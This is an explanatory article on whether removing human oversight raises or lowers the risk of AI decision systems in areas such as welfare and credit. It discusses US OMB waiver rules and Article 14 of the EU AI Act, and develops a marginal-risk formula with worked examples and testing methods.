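# Comparing the risks of AI systems with and without human oversight

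## What human oversight is and what removing it means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's power to check, correct, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The person with that power, the overseer, may be a caseworker who signs off a machine's benefits decision, a technician who can shut the system down, or an official who hears complaints about it. Public bodies and companies now use automated systems to help decide who receives welfare, credit, a job interview or a diagnosis, and some of these organisations want the systems to act without waiting for a person. Removing the overseer can raise the risk of harm if that person would have caught the system's mistakes, or lower it if they would have replaced a correct output with a wrong one or acted too late.

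*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data, similarly defines oversight as having at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The ability to intervene is the most demanding requirement. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could watch and advise but had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so its members were not overseers in this sense.

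### The forms oversight takes

Oversight comes in four main forms, which differ in when the overseer acts and in which errors the overseer gets to see.

Approval is the strictest form of oversight. The system proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Regulators often call this having a "human in the loop". The overseer sees every case, at least in principle, and can stop an error before it affects anyone.

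Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The overseer sees patterns and alarms more than single cases, and has to notice trouble in time to act. The EDPS considers real-time supervision the most consequential kind, because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect, and its paper covers only that kind.

In a performance review, someone examines a batch of past decisions, such as a month's worth, works out how often the system was wrong and for whom, and has it corrected or withdrawn. This protects future applicants better than those whose applications have already been decided.

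In an appeal, the person who received a decision starts the review by asking a human to look at it again. The overseer sees only the cases that people bring, which leaves out people who do not know that a machine decided, people who give up, and nearly everyone who benefited from an error.

### One benefits decision

Suppose a woman applies for income support. An AI system compares her payslips and bank records with the income she declared, finds a mismatch, and classifies her as ineligible. This is wrong because one of the payments was a loan from her sister.

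With approval in place, a caseworker opens the file before any letter goes out. If the caseworker asks about the payment, the error is caught before the woman is refused. If the agency drops approval and keeps everything else, the refusal goes out at once. A supervisor watching the daily figures will probably miss one extra refusal, but would notice if refusals doubled overnight. A quarterly review might find that the system misreads family loans, and the agency could then fix the fault for later applicants. The woman can appeal, and if she wins, she gets her money some weeks late, having found the mistake herself.

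So the agency has removed a human but still has human oversight. It has changed when someone can catch the error and who is harmed by it until then. Stopping the monitoring, ending the reviews or closing the route of appeal would each remove a different protection. The agency could also send only some cases to a person. The EDPS, using a welfare system as its example, recommends that the system alert an operator, and hand over control where necessary, when income records conflict with declared income or when an applicant's hardship is undocumented. The woman's file would then go to a caseworker while simpler files went straight through. This works only if somebody has built the handover, and the EDPS warns that a system with no explicit mechanism for deferring to a person may register high uncertainty and carry on regardless.

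Approval can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed a tool that sorted people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. When operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, and the EDPS advises organisations to treat such a system as if it ran without human involvement. Experiments have measured how often overseers defer like this. A signature on a form does not prove that oversight existed, and removing a person who only signed may change very little.

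Anyone who claims that an organisation has "removed human oversight" therefore needs to specify which form it removed, from which decisions, and what oversight remains.

### The same system, with and without its overseer

Comparing two arrangements shows what an overseer contributes. In the retained arm, the AI system works with its overseer. In the removed arm, the same system does the same job without one. The marginal risk is the risk of the removed arm minus the risk of the retained arm, so it is positive when removing the overseer increases risk and negative when removal reduces it.

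Measuring the effect of removing human oversight requires comparing the AI alone with the AI and its overseer together. People often compare the AI with a human working alone instead. Suppose caseworkers without AI get 12 of every 100 claims wrong, and the AI alone gets 8 wrong. If a caseworker overseeing the AI reduces the errors to 5, removing the caseworker adds 3 errors per 100 claims. If the caseworker overturns more good decisions than bad ones and the errors rise to 10, removing the caseworker prevents 2 errors. Evidence that AI outperforms unaided people therefore cannot settle whether to keep the overseer, because the error rates for the AI alone and the human alone are the same in both cases.

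Rules for the US federal government use both comparisons. They appear in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. Before an agency deploys an AI system with significant effects on the public, it must write an impact assessment that sets out the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". This compares the AI with whatever the agency used before, which may well have been people working alone. The memorandum also contains a test of the other kind, on the effect of a single safeguard on a system that the agency means to use in any case.

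### The waiver test in M-25-21

The memorandum, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI used for decisions on federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules simply by adding a person to the process.

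Several of the minimum practices are forms of oversight. Agencies must have people periodically review the system's use where feasible, ensure human oversight and intervention "suitable for high-impact use cases", and, when appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts. The Office of Management and Budget states in a footnote that each practice serves an independent purpose and can function without the others, so American federal policy already treats oversight as having separable parts.

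It also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive one or more of the requirements for a specific system. The officer must first carry out a risk assessment of that system in its context and give a written finding on one of two grounds. The first is that complying would, "overall", make people's safety or rights less secure. The second is that complying would hold up the agency's critical work to an unacceptable degree.

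The first ground is a demanding legal version of the marginal-risk question. An agency that wanted to drop its caseworkers' approval would have to find that the system is more dangerous with them than without them, not just that they make no difference. The word "overall" makes this harder, because the agency must weigh a gain in safety against a loss of rights, or the reverse, and reach a single conclusion.

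The second ground requires no such comparison. The agency must still carry out a risk assessment, but it has to find only that the requirement obstructs its work. For example, it could conclude that approval by caseworkers prevents many wrongful refusals but creates an unacceptable backlog, and waive the requirement without showing that applicants will be as safe afterwards. Readers of a waiver therefore need to know which ground it rests on, because only a waiver on the first ground amounts to a claim that removing the safeguard reduces risk.

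The procedure offers some protection against careless use. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report its scope, justification and evidence to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it, and the memorandum does not require the budget office to approve it. Small pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet certain conditions, and the scheme does not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

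A human check could make a system more dangerous by delaying an urgent response. A footnote in the memorandum gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that may have to act immediately and automatically to prevent harm. The Office wrote that requiring a person to approve its activation "would not be practicable". It did not write that approval would add danger, but that follows from the example. If a system detects a fire and must release a suppressant within seconds, the fire grows while the system waits for somebody to press a button. Even a perfectly attentive overseer who always agreed with the machine would do harm through the delay. Under the footnote, agencies must still work out the appropriate oversight and accountability for such a mechanism. Someone may still test it, review its false alarms and answer for its failures, even if nobody approves each activation.

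This is about as clear a case for removing oversight as there is, because the harm is immediate, the right action is known in advance, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed fire. A decision on income support has none of these features. The woman with the loan from her sister loses little if a caseworker takes a day to read her file, but she may lose a lot if nobody reads it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

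The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers (the firms that put a system on the market) to build the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

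Article 14 then requires that the overseer be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Another requirement is that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, so the legislators evidently did not assume that human oversight would be reliable.

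Article 14 requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that acts alone could comply if an operator monitors it and can stop it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 has no general waiver like the American one, so a firm cannot avoid oversight by showing that its system is safer unsupervised. It could only argue that light oversight is proportionate.

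These rules do not bind anyone yet. Under the original Act, all rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment, which had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in regulated products, which Annex I covers, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission gives the same months, with August 2028 for the full roll-out. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published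 only one of the standards, on quality management, after missing deadlines in April and August 2025.

### Keep it, remove it or move it

These rules reflect three broad views of what to do with the overseer, which people in the financial sector have recently been debating in public.

The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, wants to keep people overseeing AI by default. Its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, described this position in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (May 2026). The authority has been meeting national supervisors to ensure that human bankers adequately oversee the processes that AI increasingly handles, including the repetitive middle- and back-office work that bank executives hope to do with fewer staff. The EDPS also considers it essential that automated systems are not left to take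 uncontrolled decisions affecting fundamental rights.

A second view is that a safeguard should be removed where it does not help. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation, and the waiver lets them do so in high-impact cases. Oversight is still the default in those cases, and an agency that wants to drop it must justify doing so.

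The third view is that oversight belongs at the level of the institution. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought that having a human in the loop to check individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They said firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI.

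Part of the case for this is practical. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held in February, participants from regulated firms said that agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves, was challenging the idea of a human in the loop. At the end of June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", Reuters reported (Seers, 2026). She added, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024.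 An agent can make far more payments in an hour than the handful a person can approve.

This is an argument that approval is impractical at scale, but it does not show that removing approval is safe. It is closer to the second ground of the American waiver than to the first. Making an executive responsible for a process gives them a reason to look for errors, but does not by itself catch any.

The three camps also disagree less than they seem to. The EDPS wants to keep oversight but concedes that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes, and concludes that organisations should design the role properly. The Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials share much of this doubt but conclude that responsibility should sit higher up. A bank that stopped approving each routine transaction, but kept staff who monitored the system and could halt it, might satisfy both these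 officials and the European Banking Authority. The disagreement matters when approval is the only form of oversight that could have caught an error in time. A well-run process may be enough protection against a mistaken charge that the bank can refund next week, but it is much less clear that it is enough for a tenant who loses her home before the quarterly review is finished.

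## What a comparison must show

A caseworker who oversees an AI system can lower or raise the number of wrong decisions. The effect depends on how often the system errs, how many of those errors the caseworker notices, and how often the caseworker changes a right decision to a wrong one. A short formula combines these rates with the harm from each kind of mistake to give the marginal risk of removing the caseworker.

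### The marginal risk formula

The AI's error rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the overseer corrects. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer replaces with wrong ones. An uncorrected AI error causes a loss L1 and a wrongful override causes a loss L2, in whatever unit the organisation uses for harm. Waiting for the overseer causes an average harm d per decision.

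In the removed arm every AI error stands, so the expected loss per decision is p·L1. In the retained arm the loss has three parts: the errors that the overseer misses, p·(1 − c)·L1, the correct outputs that the overseer spoils, (1 − p)·f·L2, and the delay, d. Subtracting the retained arm from the removed arm leaves

marginal risk = p·c·L1 − (1 − p)·f·L2 − d

The first term is the harm the overseer prevents, and the other two are harm the overseer causes. Removing the overseer raises risk when the result is positive. Errors the overseer misses are not included because they happen with or without oversight.

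Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The formula above applies the same reasoning to one AI system with and without its overseer.

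Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with an AI system. Its overseers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct outputs. A missed error and a wrongly overturned output do equal harm, and the delay from review does none.

| | AI error rate of 4% | AI error rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the overseer | 400 | 200 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 120 | 60 |
| Correct outputs the overseer spoils | 96 | 98 |
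| Errors with the overseer | 376 | 238 |
| Effect of removal | 24 more errors | 38 fewer errors |

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns. A better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil, so the same person does more harm than good. The two effects cancel when p·c equals (1 − p)·f, so the break-even error rate is f/(c + f), or about 3.2%.

Several recent definitions of effective oversight in effect require a positive marginal risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, ask that it reliably reduce the risks of using the system, and the EDPS asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. The overseer in the right-hand column corrects 60 errors but fails all of these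 tests, so reporting only those corrections would make that person look like a valuable safeguard.

Equal losses are a strong assumption, though. At an error rate of 2%, oversight still reduces total losses if an AI error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful override (0.98 × 0.01 divided by 0.02 × 0.30). In a benefits office the ratio could easily be higher. If the AI's typical error leaves someone unable to pay rent, while the typical wrongful override pays a small sum to someone not entitled to it, the agency should keep its overseers even though they increase the number of mistakes. The comparison therefore depends on how the agency weighs different harms, including harms to rights, as well as on the number of errors.

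Delay can turn a net benefit from oversight into a net harm. At an error rate of 4%, the overseer prevents a net 24 errors per 10,000 decisions. If the average wait per decision does more than 0.24% as much harm as an error, the delay outweighs that benefit.

### Why the overseer's rates do not stay fixed

An agency that orders its overseers to catch more errors cannot expect f to stay the same. Signal detection theory, which studies how people tell signals from noise, separates an observer's skill from their readiness to raise an alarm. In its standard form, skill equals z(c) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this to people checking AI-assisted work and points out that a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards them for being suspicious.

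Changing how readily an overseer intervenes can have a large effect on the total number of errors. An overseer who catches 30% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs has a skill score of about 1.8. If a manager tells this overseer to be more suspicious, and the share of correct outputs spoiled rises to 5%, the same skill gives a catch rate of about 56%. At an AI error rate of 4%, however, total errors per 10,000 outputs rise from 376 to 655. If the manager instead tells the overseer to intervene only when nearly certain, and the share spoiled falls to 0.1%, the catch rate drops to about 10%. At an AI error rate of 2%, this gives 190 errors, compared with 200 with no overseer and 238 with the overseer's original approach.

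The rates also shift as the AI improves. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. So an agency that measures c on a test set where a third of the files contain errors cannot use that figure for a system that errs 2% of the time.

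A sensible overseer might even choose to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who spends the ideal amount of time checking AI drafts. As the drafts improve, the worker spends less time checking and misses a larger share of the errors that remain. The proportion of finished drafts that contain an error therefore stays the same until checking stops being worthwhile. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and dealing with one that the worker misses takes ten hours. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error.

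A wrong belief about the AI's quality can do more damage. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the system drafting its documents made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer skipped seven more of the nine figures in each document than a reviewer who knew the true rate, and errors survived in 22.5% of the documents instead of none. People may not react as sharply as this one model, but the experiment shows that a reviewer can catch far fewer errors without becoming less able to find them.

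### Comparing without ground truth: MARIA

The formula requires ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome that evaluators use to score a decision. Organisations often lack it. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the Australian research agency CSIRO, gives four reasons: the truth may be unknowable, it may arrive only after years, it may cost too much to establish, or an organisation may not collect it because it would rather not measure its own reviewers.

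Chen and colleagues define marginal risk as the new system's risk minus that of the existing arrangement, and try to estimate it without ground truth. They propose three kinds of measurement. Predictability is whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. Evaluators test what they call interaction dominance by having two systems compete in games, such as trying to persuade each other.

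In their case study, an organisation has two people score each application and calls in a third if the scores are too far apart. The proposal was to replace one of the two with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers scored each application ten times and also tried paraphrased versions. Human and AI scores were both stable, but humans generally agreed with the AI less than with each other, and the AI's scores may have favoured large vendors slightly. The study covers only the first two of the framework's four phases. It usefully identifies where the two arrangements differ, but does not establish which is riskier.

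The main weakness is in the first measurement, which treats a more consistent system as a less risky one. A benefits system that counts every family loan as income gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, so its self-consistency is perfect. A system that classified the loan correctly seven times out of ten would score worse, even though it would wrongly refuse fewer people. Inconsistency is evidence of error, since a system that gives two different answers to one file must be wrong at least once, but consistency does not show that the answers are right.

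Experiments on LLMs support this. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked models each test question 50 times. On one set of results from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the models were highly consistent on 77% of entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether ten models judged their own output by the same concepts they had used to produce it. The more consistent models reproduced more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency differs from consistency across repeated runs in MARIA, so the result casts doubt on the general assumption more than it directly tests the framework.

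Agreement between different systems, another of MARIA's measures, has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

MARIA also uses the existing arrangement as the baseline and assumes that its risk is tolerable. If the human reviewers have been treating one group unfairly, an AI that copies them adds no marginal risk. Repeated comparisons can also hide a decline. If each new version of a system adds half a percentage point to the error rate, and the agency compares it only with the previous version, six small changes can pass while the error rate rises by three points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same danger among AI developers, who use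 different baselines when they report marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. An agency should therefore keep the same baseline across comparisons and publish the total number of errors in each arm along with the difference.

To decide whether to keep an overseer, the agency can check only the files where the overseer changed the AI's output, because both arms reach the same decision on the rest. In the worked example with a 4% error rate, that means 216 files out of 10,000. The agency needs to save the AI's original output with the final decision and have an independent assessor judge the changed files without knowing which answer came from the AI. This gives the difference in errors between the two arms, but it does not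 detect the 280 errors that the overseer misses. To estimate those, the agency must also check a random sample of unchanged files. The method does not help where the correct answer cannot be known.

### A risk formula that leaves out wrongful overrides

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from AI failures and ask how many of them end in harm. They write expected loss as

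E[Loss] = P(F) · P(H | F, A) · E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. P(H | F, A) is useful because it separates the quality of the controls around a system from the quality of the system. If a failed output causes harm whenever it is carried out, and only then, P(H | F, A) equals the share of failed outputs that are carried out. An organisation could estimate this share from a log of near misses.

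They use the example of an imaginary lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. In the highly automated version, 85% of failures lead to harm, at an expected cost of $1,275,000 a month. With human review, only 15% do, and the expected cost falls to $225,000. Review saves $1,050,000 a month and costs $100,000, so it appears to be an excellent investment.

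In the notation above, this saving is the first term of the marginal risk formula. The other two terms, for harm from wrongful overrides and from delay, are missing because Srivastava and Sah assume from the start that harm requires an AI failure. A wrongful override does harm when the AI was right, so their proof sets that harm to zero. It leaves out harm from delay for the same reason.

Wrongful overrides greatly reduce the saving in the example. The lender's AI gets 970 applications right each month. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of those, and each mistake also costs $50,000, they cause $485,000 of harm, and the saving falls to $565,000 before paying the staff. At a wrongful override rate of about 2.2%, the saving disappears. A wrongly rejected borrower may well cost less than $50,000, and most of that cost may fall on the borrower rather than the bank. But the 85% and 15% are also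 invented, so the example does not show that oversight is worth its cost.

The framework also measures automation in a way that can hide the effect of oversight. It scores three things from 0 to 1: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. The overall level, A, is the highest of the three scores. A system that decides by itself scores 1 on the first, so its overall level is 1 even if someone is watching and can stop it. An agency that dropped approval but kept good monitoring would get the same score as one that dropped both. The paper mentions averages and products as alternatives, and either would distinguish these cases better.

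Finally, the equation treats the failure rate as independent of the level of automation, but automation might lower or raise it. A firm might test a system more carefully because nobody will be checking it. Heavy automation might also discourage testing, which Srivastava and Sah suggest may have happened before the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012. They acknowledge this limitation and leave the empirical work to others. Their equation is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm an overseer prevents, but not the overseer's net effect.

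### What a sound comparison needs

The supervised and unsupervised arms of a comparison should handle the same cases. Suppose an agency lets its AI decide the simple files alone and assigns overseers to the hard ones. The unsupervised files might have a 1% error rate and the supervised ones 6%, even if the overseers are preventing a lot of harm. The agency can avoid this problem by assigning files to the two arms at random, or by recording both the AI's output and the final decision for every file. Both arms must also use the same AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

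The overseers in the test should be the people who will do the job, with the usual caseload, tools and time limits. A volunteer who knows that a researcher has planted errors will read more closely than a caseworker at the end of a long week. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, an AI that writes software. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A comparison should therefore measure the share of errors that overseers catch, rather than rely on how confident they feel.

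An agency that expects removing human oversight to increase the number of decisions should multiply each arm's loss per decision by that arm's volume. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because applicants now use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Each decision is safer, but the number of harmful approvals rises by half. A comparison of loss per decision alone would not show this increase.

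A fair comparison also includes better oversight, since an agency that finds its overseers harmful could raise the threshold for overriding, as in the example above, or send them fewer files instead of removing them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for deciding which files to send. Review is worthwhile when the probability that the AI is correct is below 1 minus the error rate that remains after review, minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. If an error costs $100, a review costs $2 and reviewers leave 1% of items wrong, a person should review any item the AI is less than 97% likely to have got right. The threshold drops to 79% if an error costs only $10, so a single threshold for every kind of case will usually be wrong.

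Another design hides the AI's answer from the person, so they cannot defer to it. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person and the AI judge each case independently and a rule combines their answers, which improved accuracy. If an agency compares removing human review only with a badly designed review process, it learns that the process is bad, but that is a weak reason to remove review altogether.

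Evaluators should treat an AI's repeated errors as correlated. Ten mistakes by ten tired caseworkers probably have different causes, but an AI that misreads family loans will do so in every office on the same day. If that one fault causes 50 refusals, they are statistically much closer to one observation than to 50. Correlation can also make an overseer more valuable, because a caseworker who spots the pattern and reports it may prevent hundreds of later errors. A catch rate counted file by file leaves out those prevented errors.

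Extra checkers also help less when their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that individually accurate models and models from the same developer share more of their errors, so a second model is a doubtful replacement for a human overseer. People share errors too. In the labelling experiments, pooling more people's judgments usually reduced mistakes, but not in one condition where only 10% of cases were targets. Individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, and a majority vote missed even more.

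A comparison should include results for each affected group because an average can hide opposite effects. In the earlier example with an overall error rate of 2%, suppose the AI errs on 1% of 9,000 applicants from a majority group and 11% of 1,000 from a minority. With the same overseers for both groups, removing oversight prevents about 62 errors in the majority and adds about 24 in the minority, so the total falls by 38. An agency that published only the total could present this as a safety improvement, even though the minority group, a tenth of its applicants, had become worse off.

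Finally, each estimate needs a range. In the worked example with a 4% error rate, removing the overseer adds 24 errors. That figure is the difference between 120 corrections and 96 wrongful overrides, and either number could easily vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 fewer errors to 53 more, so even 10,000 decisions would not be enough to tell whether the overseer helps.

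When inputs are guesses, evaluators can vary them and check whether the conclusion still holds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food benefits programme, is a good example. It compares human review of only the cases that an AI flags with a combined approach that adds ordinary review of other cases. The simulation varied the AI's detection rate and the reviewers' success rate, one at a time, between 60% and 100%. Between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the error target under the first approach, and between 24 and 27 did under the combined approach. The combined approach therefore ranked higher throughout the range tested, although this result still depends on the simulation's other assumptions.

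### Non-inferiority

An organisation that wants to remove human oversight often hopes to show only that decisions will be no worse without it. A suitable test for this is a non-inferiority test. The organisation first chooses a margin, the largest increase in errors it would accept. It then runs the system with and without oversight and calculates the largest increase in errors that is reasonably compatible with the data. If this upper limit is below the margin, the organisation can claim that removing oversight does not make decisions unacceptably worse.

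Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence. Suppose an agency runs 500 cases in each arm and finds 20 errors with overseers and 30 without. The difference of two percentage points is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 4.3 points, so the data are compatible with the error rate more than doubling. A smaller trial would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so if the lack of one counted as proof of safety, an agency could get almost any system accepted as safe by testing it on too few cases.

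Proper tests need larger samples. Suppose both arms truly have an error rate of 4% and the margin is one percentage point. For an 80% chance of passing, with a one-sided 5% test, the number of cases per arm is

n = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.01² ≈ 4,750

The agency needs more cases if errors are correlated. If the cases fall into groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, it needs 2.9 times as many, or almost 13,800 per arm. It needs fewer if it scores the same files with and without the overseer. If the overseer changes 2% of decisions, as often for the worse as for the better, about 1,240 independent files would be enough, because the two arms would differ on only about 25 of them. Very rare harms require far larger samples.

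The choice of margin is partly a moral one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a user study, set a margin of $0.05 for one of its tests, based on pilot data and a judgment about what difference would matter in practice. That is reasonable for a small experiment on how people use AI. In a benefits system with a 4% error rate, a margin of one percentage point allows a quarter more errors, or 100 more wrong decisions for every 10,000 people. The agency should not choose the margin alone, and certainly not after seeing the results.

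A system without oversight can also pass while being worse than one with it. In the worked example with a 4% error rate, the best estimate is that removing oversight adds 24 errors per 10,000, with an upper limit of about 48. Both are below a margin of 100, so the arm without oversight passes. An American agency could not use such a result to justify a waiver under the first ground in M-25-21, because that ground requires a finding that the safeguard increases risk, and so the agency would need evidence that the arm without oversight is better.

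### Who has to prove it

Most organisations will start without good estimates of c and f, so it matters a great deal who has to produce them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that the institution should produce them. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it. Green concluded that most research found people unable to do what these policies expected of them, and that the policies therefore gave false reassurance and shifted blame onto front-line staff.

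Green proposes reversing the presumption, so that regulators assume oversight does not work until an agency shows that it does. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence for the form of oversight it plans. The evidence would come from laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the system, and from monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology.

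If the evidence for oversight is missing, Green would usually leave the decision to people, without the algorithm, rather than let the algorithm act alone. But when a trustworthy algorithm makes decisions that need little discretion, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. The marginal risk formula gives the same result when p is very low. Green's evidence comes from research up to 2021 on risk scores and other decision aids, so it is better support for the demand for testing than for predictions about how today's overseers would perform.

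One objection to testing is that it delays useful systems. In the earlier example, caseworkers without AI got 12 of every 100 claims wrong, and caseworkers overseeing an AI got 5 wrong. For an office with 1,000 claims a month, each month of delay would mean 70 more wrong decisions.

Tests also require money and expertise. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that organisations might have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They want to avoid an undue burden on firms, but they do not defend going without evidence. Oversight can fail even when a checklist confirms that a stop button exists and that staff attended a training course. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, running experiments where a checklist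 gives no clear answer. They also warn that vague standards can hold back adoption, especially in small firms that cannot tell whether they comply.

The argument from delay assumes that the new arrangement is better, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Some of the evidence also takes fairly little work to gather. If an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of about 3/q cases, that shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. For the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, the sample would be 352 cases. An agency could use this result to judge whether its AI is good enough to consider dropping review, but not to judge how good its overseers are.

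The dispute is about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green's default is a person working without the algorithm. The American waiver keeps the safeguard in place unless an agency justifies dropping it, which protects against careless removal but lets an untested overseer stay indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to introduce the system with its overseers, record every override and evaluate the changed decisions within a few months. This suits decisions that the organisation can quickly correct, such as a delayed refund. For pretrial detention, Green's demand for evidence before adoption is the better rule, because a wrongly detained defendant cannot get those months back.

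## Measuring harm to rights and to the public interest

To use the marginal risk formula, an organisation has to assign a loss to each kind of mistake. For a physical injury, it can use days in hospital or the compensation a court would award. Harm to someone's rights is harder to measure, partly because it may leave no record. The woman whose sister's loan counted as income knows that the agency refused her, but she may not know that a machine misread a payment. If she assumes the agency is right and does not appeal, the agency's files will record the refusal as correct.

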